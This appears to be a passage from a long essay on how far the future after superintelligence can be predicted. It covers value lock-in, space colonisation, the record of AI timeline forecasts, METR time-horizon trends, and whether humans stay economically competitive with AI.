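MacAskill thinks much historical change happened because rulers died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and had to deal with new technology and foreign rivals. Advanced AI could weaken all these causes. Rulers might live indefinitely or upload their minds, and could design later generations to agree with them. People might also eventually discover nearly every important technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that religious believers might alter their own minds to make losing their faith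 almost impossible.

A government might not need to achieve all this at once. It could first secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per stage, the government would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, which would cover more than 10,000 years. If the risk halved at each stage, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 percent and so on, the government would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

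Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values. He writes on Overcoming Bias that companies, cities and nations can last a very long time, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it becomes harder to maintain and eventually stops working well. He thinks MacAskill's argument depends on one power taking over quickly, which he considers unlikely. Even a power that ruled Earth's civilization for ages would probably have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. That competition would limit lock-in only on a timescale far longer than anyone now plans for.

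Holden Karnofsky finds lock-in plausible, but in *weak point in most important century lock in*, on his blog Cold Takes, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill, a leading advocate of lock-in, expects events this century to reduce the variance in how valuable the future will be by about a third. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of possibilities, would then fall by only about 18 percent, so most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100.

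Lock-in also helps later forecasters more than present ones. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins, although the ball always ends up in one slot. Even if present forecasters know that history will settle into one outcome, they can't tell which one without learning something about our particular situation, such as what values the people closest to building superintelligence hold.

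### Expansion into space

Bostrom's boldest prediction in 1998 was that a superintelligence would start "a spherical colonization wave", spreading through space at a large fraction of the speed of light. It draws on nearly all the arguments above, and it needs at least nine premises:

1. Superintelligence arrives, and some agent capable of space travel survives the transition.
2. A probe can reach such a speed, survive collisions with dust, slow down, and build an industry when it arrives.
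3. Someone can collect enough energy to launch the probes.
4. At least one agent wants the resources of other stars, for their own sake or as a means to something else.
5. That agent doesn't have something better to do at home.
6. No rival or government stops it.
7. The probes and their descendants keep the goal of expanding, even when they are too far away for anyone to correct them.
8. The agent is in enough of a hurry to pay for high speed.
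9. No other civilization already occupies the surrounding space.

The energy premise looks fairly safe. Accelerating one kilogram to half the speed of light takes at least 1.4 × 10^16 joules, more than the world uses in ten minutes. But in less than four seconds, the Sun produces enough energy for 100 billion one-kilogram probes, roughly one for every star in the galaxy. These figures leave out waste and the energy needed to slow down. Forethought estimates that probes traveling very close to the speed of light could reach every star system in the galaxy, and every other galaxy, using minutes or hours of the Sun's output.

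Other premises are harder to judge. A probe traveling at half the speed of light needs over 100 times as much energy as one going a tenth as fast, so a patient agent with no rivals might choose to send slower probes. Vinge speculated that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. A world government might also ban expansion, and more effective lock-in would make the ban last longer.

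If each premise had a 90 percent chance of being true and they were independent, there would be a 39 percent chance that all nine were true. But some premises make others more likely. Competition among many agents, for instance, makes it more likely that at least one will want to expand and will be in a hurry. The absence of visible aliens is evidence against the prediction, because if such waves usually followed superintelligence, an older civilization might have reached us already. It may also mean that civilizations are very rare. Vinge thought self-destruction would explain the absence of visible aliens better than the singularity would.

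Even at 39 percent, the prediction could be useful. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely. MacAskill points out that a rule of "finders keepers" would then favor the groups that were most powerful when settlement began. People who think such a wave of settlement is reasonably likely therefore have a reason to discuss the rules before anyone can launch a probe. Some of the individual probabilities are little more than guesses, but the physics and the reasoning about competition are evidence about what would happen, and the strong unpredictability claim is true only if no such evidence exists.

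### Whether anyone could have a reason to steer

Bostrom objected that anyone who accepted the strong claim would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because no plan could look better than any other. This doesn't prove the claim false, since the truth might be discouraging. But anyone who thinks that some ways of building superintelligence are clearly more dangerous than others already rejects the strong claim.

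MacAskill argues that preventing extinction also depends on predictions, even though a defender of the strong claim could say that a future with people in it is simply better than an empty one. If humanity died out, he thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilization. If none did, there might be about a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle this part of space. The region would then have about a one in four chance of staying empty, and the value of preventing extinction would depend largely on whether our replacements would do worse than us. An AI system that replaced humanity would probably build its own civilization, so the same question would arise immediately.

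Another reply is that people can have reasons to act that don't depend on forecasts. I. J. Good proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Someone could follow the rule because it seemed right, without knowing whether superintelligences would follow it too. Vinge liked the rule but admitted it was hard to explain what anyone would gain by following it. The rule would give people a reason to treat animals better but wouldn't help engineers choose between two designs.

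Vinge's answer in 1993 was that people start the process themselves. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and wrote that "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions" and so can make the outcome less harmful. He added that the right nudge might not be clear. This freedom would be useless if nobody could ever tell a good nudge from a bad one, so his reply works only for someone who holds the weak claim and thinks people can learn a little about where the singularity will lead.

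Even a slight ability to predict outcomes may be enough to guide decisions. Suppose a cheap safety measure raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent. The outcome is still almost as uncertain as a coin toss, but the measure is well worth taking when billions of lives depend on the result.

### Porter's scenario matrix

Mitchell Porter, another participant in the 1998 discussion, suggested a way to think about the singularity without choosing a single forecast. He proposed collecting every scenario, including those in which no singularity happens, and identifying the assumptions that distinguish them. Each assumption becomes a question, which forms one axis of a matrix. Each cell then stands for one possible set of answers, and an empty cell is a scenario nobody has worked out yet.

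The matrix grows quickly. With six questions and three possible answers to each, it has 729 cells. Vinge liked the idea and joked that a science-fiction writer could find stories in nearly all of them, but he also saw advantages in concentrating on three or four scenarios. A version with two questions shows which sources of knowledge might help in which futures:

| | One dominant power | Many competing powers |
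|---|---|---|
| **Values stay fixed** | The creators' values, perhaps locked in | Bargains between several sets of values, with economics as a guide to the terms |
| **Values keep changing** | Little beyond instrumental convergence | Selection for whatever spreads best |

Physical and mathematical limits apply in all four cells. The hardest future to forecast is the one in which a single power rules and its values keep changing, because neither competition nor a fixed goal would guide its behavior.

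Vinge thought that comparing scenarios could show people which symptoms to watch for and which strategies were safest. For example, a forecaster who saw one company pull far ahead of its rivals would pay more attention to the left-hand column and look into that company's values. A government that didn't know which column to expect could look for policies that worked reasonably well in both. Better methods for checking what an AI system is trying to do would help a single power keep its system under control and help competing powers verify one another's promises.

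The matrix doesn't include probabilities, and a policy that works in most cells is a bad choice if the world is almost certain to end up in one of the others. Porter also wanted computer models of the world that included technologies such as mind uploading, but he warned that the models would be only as good as their assumptions.

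## How forecasts of AI have fared

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. If forecasts of AI have a prediction horizon, there should be a lead time beyond which past forecasts were no better than guesses from general background knowledge. If that horizon is shrinking, recent forecasts should go wrong sooner than older ones did.

### Seventy years of dates

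The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, who gave AI its name, wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought ten scientists could make a significant advance on at least one of these in two months. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) think this would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, since it came from leading experts with a sensible plan, but it was wrong by decades. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, did better in 1965, when he compared the field to alchemy and predicted that the optimism would fade.

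Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had already tested such predictions more widely in 2012. Their database held 257 statements about the future of AI made between 1950 and 2012, and 95 of these gave a timeline. They converted each timeline into a single date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as those that could still come true.

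AI is hard to forecast partly because feedback comes slowly. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task often and soon find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts that AI will arrive in twenty years has to wait that long to find out.

A popular explanation for the predicted dates was that forecasters hoped to be rescued from death. In 1993, Pattie Maes of MIT found that her colleagues expected people to upload their minds into computers roughly when they themselves would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly later named this the Maes–Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence of the pattern in their much larger collection of predictions, since many people expected AI to arrive well before or well after the end of their own lives.

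Ray Kurzweil attached dates to enough of his predictions for others to score them. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers judge those in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and the predictions did surprisingly well. But Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate, which is a reason to be careful with any forecaster's self-assessment. One of his later predictions, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, came true early, at least for the popular version of the test.

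Surveys collect forecasts from many people rather than one. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence, and their most common answer was more than fifty years. At a Dartmouth anniversary conference in 2006, 41 percent of respondents thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent thought they never would. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 experts, 170 replied, and their median dates were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for a 50 percent chance, and 2075 for a 90 percent chance.

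Two larger surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues followed in 2022 and 2023. The year by which respondents, taken together, gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the first survey to 2047 in the second. The estimate can't have been very firm if it shifted by 13 years in one year.

### Forecasts that have come due

The best-documented test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on a particular threat, and others were superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters finished in the top 2 percent of a large geopolitical forecasting tournament or did very well in its public successor. The institute has now scored 38 of the 172 questions. The table gives the average probabilities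 each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

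Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters missed by more. The four errors are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

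Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual, but it didn't beat the trend rule. By a strict standard, human judgment added little to forecasts two or three years ahead. However, the rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

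Shorter-term forecasts have done somewhat better. The annual State of AI Report ends with predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The 48 percent success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how bold the predictions were. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey that asked for numerical forecasts. Respondents expected a top score of 88 percent on a test of fixing real software faults, but the actual top score was 81 percent. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

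Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow.

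The errors in AI forecasts have changed direction. Early researchers expected far too much, and Dreyfus was right to doubt them. Someone who had learned that lesson by 2022 and discounted every bold claim about AI would have expected too little. Forecasters can correct a consistent bias only if they know it still applies.

### "What 2026 Looks Like" and "AI 2027"

A scenario describes a sequence of events instead of answering separate questions. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the near future. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* credits it with foreseeing the boom in chatbots and the use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. That verdict is informal, with no score for each claim, and it is subject to a selection effect because people are more likely to reread an old scenario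 that turned out well. Still, Kokotajlo wrote it before ChatGPT existed, and luck alone can't easily explain a description that specific.

His later scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and makes many numerical predictions. AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It divided the actual progress on each measure by the predicted progress and concluded that events were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The best score on the software test was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion a few months late.

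Most of the qualitative predictions in *AI 2027* held up. AI agents were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and specialized coding agents caught on before general assistants did. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, estimated that events were only about a month behind the scenario for mid-2025. But the scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, and its authors later estimated the real lead at two months or less.

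By August 2026, the estimated pace had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists two clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and a survey of how much the public cared about AI did not show the predicted rise. AI's speed-up of AI research was also well behind schedule, partly because the authors had overestimated it at the start.

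In November that last measure seemed to reverse. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

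Another comparison gives nearly the opposite result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data published by OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks their systems can complete in actual research work with an 80 percent chance of success. The task lengths implied by *AI 2027* were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. The scenario was therefore five months too slow by one measure and about a hundredfold too optimistic by the other. Both could be true if AI speeds up research by doing many short pieces of it. In that case, *AI 2027* was roughly right about the pace and wrong about how it would come about.

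Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead lengthened their timelines during 2025, then shortened them. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only even odds that AI would surpass human AI researchers before 2029. By November all the authors thought this likely in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Forecasters should revise their dates in response to new evidence, but a date that can move by more than a year in three months is a poor basis for a five-year plan.

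### What extrapolation got right

Trends in the inputs to AI have been much steadier. Anyone who extended the fourfold yearly growth in training computation would have done well for a decade. Scaling laws connect such inputs to results. In the form that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a language model's loss falls as a power of the computation C used to train it:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^α,

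where C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. With α near 0.05, as they found, ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 percent, whatever the starting point. Developers could therefore predict the loss of a large model before paying to train it. Genewein and colleagues call such laws highly predictive over a limited range, though simple versions sometimes break down. Even this trend is not safe from surprises, as the break in OpenAI's loss in early 2026 showed.

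The best-known trend in what AI can do is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first do a set of software tasks, so that each task has a human completion time t. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form to their successes and failures:

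P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

Here h is the 50 percent time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The parameter b measures how sharply success drops on longer tasks. The system usually finishes a task much faster than a person would, so a horizon of two hours does not mean that it works for two hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the original doubling time at around seven months between 2019 and 2025. An exponential curve fit the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did, so the data then showed no sign of a blow-up date. Growth has been faster since 2024, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months and Eli Lifland put it at 4.5 months.

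Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about five hours. Doubling every seven months would bring the best horizon to about 18 hours by the end of 2026, and doubling every four months would bring it to about 48. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that in January she predicted 24 hours for that date, with 15 to 40 as the likely range. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was then measured at about 12 hours, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

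The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had the same experience. Starting on April 20, 2026, the institute asked experts to predict the longest time horizon AI would reach at 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4, almost exactly what a seven-month doubling time would produce. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Most of the increase predicted for the next eight months had appeared in under three weeks. Extrapolating the trend was a sound method, but the panel used an outdated growth rate.

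These measurements are becoming less reliable. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, and the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

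METR added much longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the systems did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR had the systems design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful.

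Individual tests stop being useful even sooner. *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan and colleagues (2025), is a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, and the best model in the original paper scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent with tools such as web search. The tools account for some of the gain, but the best score still rose by about three points a month, and at that rate it would reach 100 percent in less than nine months. Forecasters can't extrapolate a score past 100 percent, so they have to keep moving to new tests and can't compare the results directly.

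### How far forecasters disagree now

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one in four chance of 2039 or earlier and a one in four chance of 2065 or later. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

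These dates are about twenty years later than those of Lifland and his colleagues. Some of the difference comes from the definitions, because automating "every occupation" is a much harder test than automating AI research, and one profession that is hard to automate could delay the date for years. Some also comes from timing, because the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's estimate of acceleration. But 2050 is also 24 years away, which is close to the interval experts gave in 2013 and 2023, and not far from the one Armstrong and Sotala found was habitual in older forecasts.

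Other forecasters have sharply revised their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The article also covers the many people who remain skeptical.

*The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, 2026) compares August polls of Anthropic's staff and of American adults. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI could already do, but 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. The staff know more about unreleased systems, and they also have careers and shares that depend on how AI develops. More facts about current AI would probably not close such a gap, because it comes from different views of which trends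 will continue.

### AI systems as forecasters

Better forecasters might help where people disagree, and some of them may be machines. The writer Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would need one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* compares language models with people on the same questions about real events. In October 2025, the best model was still less accurate than the superforecasters. A straight line through the scores of successive models projected that they would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Silver's estimate already looks too long, but the central date has only just passed, and the models could stay behind for another year without contradicting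 the projection.

One reader objected that the comparison is between a single model's forecast and the median of many superforecasters. The median is harder to beat because combining forecasts improves them, as it did greatly in the 2022 tournament. A model might therefore overtake the typical superforecaster well before the group. Developers could also combine several models' forecasts, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

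Language models have been answering forecasting questions for only a few years, so researchers can score them only on fairly short-term questions. Their success on these is not yet evidence that they can predict further ahead than people can.

### Wrong dates and wrong descriptions

A forecast can describe what is coming fairly well but get the date wrong. The clearest case is the Dartmouth proposal, which wrongly expected a significant advance in the summer of 1956. Machines now do much of what it described: they use language, form abstractions, solve problems once reserved for people and help to improve their successors. Dreyfus was right to doubt the early timetables, but his claim that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language now looks wrong.

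Armstrong and colleagues suggest that managers can schedule a goal fairly well if it needs only "grind", the steady application of effort and money, but that dates are hard to predict when a goal needs an insight nobody has had. Their 2014 example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and they saw no way to predict when it would be proved. Mathematicians and AI systems proved it in November 2026. If companies can now get insights by running more machines for longer, some problems of this kind may be starting to need only grind, and their dates may become easier to predict.

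Forecasts of AI have failed most often where they depended on what companies, governments and the public would choose to do. In his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his major predictions as on track, four as undecided and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fall far behind. *How did Leopold do* adds that he expected a company to reach $100 billion in yearly AI revenue by mid-2026, but the highest figure that spring was $60 billion. These misses, and the one in *AI 2027* about a Chinese project, fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's abilities are easier to foresee than its effects.

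The record suggests that AI over the next few years can be predicted only a short way ahead, and recent forecasts of abilities have gone out of date in months, whereas earlier ones lasted for years. This is only indirect evidence about the world after superintelligence, because all these forecasts concern a period in which people directed the research, built the factories and made the laws. Their work also produced the steady trends in computing. An intelligence explosion could break those trends, while lock-in could make later events far easier to predict than anything in the record.

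Good scores on short-term questions are also not enough reason to trust a forecaster about the more distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on the long-term risks to humanity was close to zero. The period Vinge gave for the singularity ends in 2030. If it arrives by then, he will have been right about the date, but that would not be evidence for his claim that nobody could see past it.

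## Whether people can stay competitive with machines

Most forecasts about society rely on what people know about one another. A forecaster can expect parents to spend money on their children, companies to need customers, and voters to punish a government that lets food run short. This knowledge is useful because people do most of the work and make nearly all the decisions. If machines did both, parents would still love their children, but a forecaster could use that fact to infer much less about where the economy was heading.

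People can be competitive with machines in their ability at tasks, their earnings from work, or their control over events without being competitive in all three. A chess grandmaster plays far worse than a phone does but can still earn a living from the game. A hospital's owners control what it does, even if none of them can set a broken leg. Evidence about one kind of competitiveness can therefore be misleading about the others.

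### Replacement, merger and separate niches

In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. He regarded this "true" technological unemployment as a symptom of the approaching singularity. Five years later he made the symptom easier to check by adding that the unemployment had to persist, so a shift of jobs from one industry to another would not count.

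Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that competition with robots could threaten people's survival as well as their jobs. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) quoted Hans Moravec, who compared robots to the northern mammals that reached South America when the Isthmus of Panama rose. Those mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that robot industries in a completely free market would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford what they needed to live. The robots could do this without being hostile, as the northern mammals did. Moravec added that governments could tax the robots and support people comfortably, perhaps for a long while.

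People might avoid replacement by merging with the machines, as Ray Kurzweil expects. When Joy asked his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, about this, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy doubted that someone who had downloaded their mind into a robot would still be the same person, or even human.

Vinge called a milder version of this "intelligence amplification". He thought it was a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He had also hoped it would be safer. But a reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge conceded that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one descended from animals that fought to survive. Psychology would help to predict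 how the first amplified humans would behave, but it would become less useful as they changed. Vinge wondered what fellow feeling a greatly enlarged mind could have for the person it had once been.

Michael Nielsen suggested that people and superintelligences might hardly compete. He used "Dominant AI" for a machine that seizes control of every area in which people care about being dominant, and "Limited AI" for one that does not. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that very intelligent machines might be equally uninterested in running human affairs. People and bacteria could both be called dominant on Earth, because they mostly live in different niches. In a Limited AI future, people would remain as predictable as before in the areas they still controlled.

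Vinge liked the comparison and agreed that people had never dominated bacteria. But he worried that even if the best superintelligences went elsewhere, "second and third rate superhumans" might stay in human territory. The comparison is also less comforting because it puts people in the position of bacteria, which people kill by the billion whenever they clean a kitchen. Bacteria survive partly because they reproduce in minutes and can live almost anywhere, and people can't do either.

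### Chess players and doctors who work with computers

One of Vinge's proposals for amplification was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov tried something similar in 1998, when he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the computer-assisted match ended 3–3. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov, who described both events in a 2010 article for *The New York Review of Books*, attributed the amateurs' result to their skill at managing their machines.

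Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In international correspondence chess, where the rules allow computers, leading players now draw nearly all their games, so they have little chance to show what a person adds. For some years, a person and a program together played better than either alone, but that advantage disappeared as the programs improved.

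Experiments on other tasks show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

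Combinations of people and AI did better at creating content than at making decisions. In many decision experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the person had to recognize when the advice was wrong. Someone who is worse than the AI at the task will often be bad at this too. Dividing the work better might improve the results. All these experiments also used systems that are now old.

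Two later trials with doctors and OpenAI's GPT-4 gave mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues had 50 doctors work through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. The doctors evidently made little use of the good advice available to them. In a 2025 trial by many of the same researchers, 92 doctors described how they would manage patients' care. Access to GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by about 6.5 points, to roughly the level of GPT-4 alone.

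The gap between machines and physicians in diagnosis has become large. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. Specialists would presumably have done better than generalists on the hard cases, but the lack of specialists doesn't easily explain the gap on the typical ones.

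Diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job. Doctors also examine patients, persuade them to take their medicine, and accept legal responsibility if something goes wrong. The study is therefore strong evidence about diagnostic ability but much weaker evidence about how many doctors hospitals will employ.

### A worked example of comparative advantage

A well-known argument in economics holds that people could find work even if machines did everything better. *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that highly skilled workers already do every task better than less skilled ones, yet both have jobs. A professor who works on an assembly line can't teach at the same time, so it makes sense for someone else to do the assembly. The same would apply to AI systems, as long as there weren't enough of them to do everything.

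Suppose that an AI system and a person can each spend an hour writing contracts or giving lessons:

| | Contracts per hour | Lessons per hour | Contracts given up for each lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI system is better at both teaching and writing contracts, but a person gives up fewer contracts to teach a lesson, and so has a comparative advantage in teaching. Suppose a town with one AI system and ten people needs 20 lessons in the next hour. If the AI system teaches them, the people can write 10 contracts, but if the people teach, the AI system can write 100. The town therefore gets 90 more contracts when the people teach.

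The example also shows the most a person can earn. A person gives two lessons in an hour, and the AI system could give them in six minutes. An employer who can rent the system won't pay the person more for that hour than six minutes of the system's time would cost. If the system rents for $200 an hour, the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If companies make copies of the system until the rent falls to $2, the person can earn at most 20 cents. The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases, because the figures in the table haven't changed.

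The rent could fall a hundredfold in a little over three years if computing costs fall fourfold a year, a rate that Genewein and colleagues consider conservative. They also cite figures showing that the price of reaching a given score on tests of reasoning, mathematics and science has fallen by an average of thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, the hundredfold fall would take less than two years.

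Whether someone can live on 20 cents an hour depends on other prices. Lessons and contracts become a hundred times cheaper along with the AI system, so 20 cents buys as many of them as $20 did before. Food may not become cheaper, because farmers need land that AI companies may want for power stations and data centers. If a day's food still costs $5, that person would have to work 25 hours a day to buy it.

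*On comparative advantage and AGI* compares human workers to horses. People still keep horses for entertainment, but there are far fewer of them than before the car. No economic law guarantees that there will be a job for everyone who wants one, or that jobs will pay above a certain level. Comparative advantage shows only that both sides are better off trading than not trading, given what each has to offer.

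*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* observes that new human tasks have so far appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, explain why this might stop. They divide jobs into very small tasks, such as reading a text or judging whether an answer is good enough. New jobs combine these tasks in new ways. Writing instructions for AI systems, for example, is a new job made up of things people could already do. A machine that could do all of these tasks could therefore do both the old jobs and the new ones.

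### When wages rise and when they fall

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) builds a general model in which the value of computing time sets a limit on wages, as the six minutes did in the example. He assumes that AI can do any work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as live performance, which does not have to. Machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work, because if only people did some of it, the amount of that work would stay fixed and limit growth in the rest of the economy.

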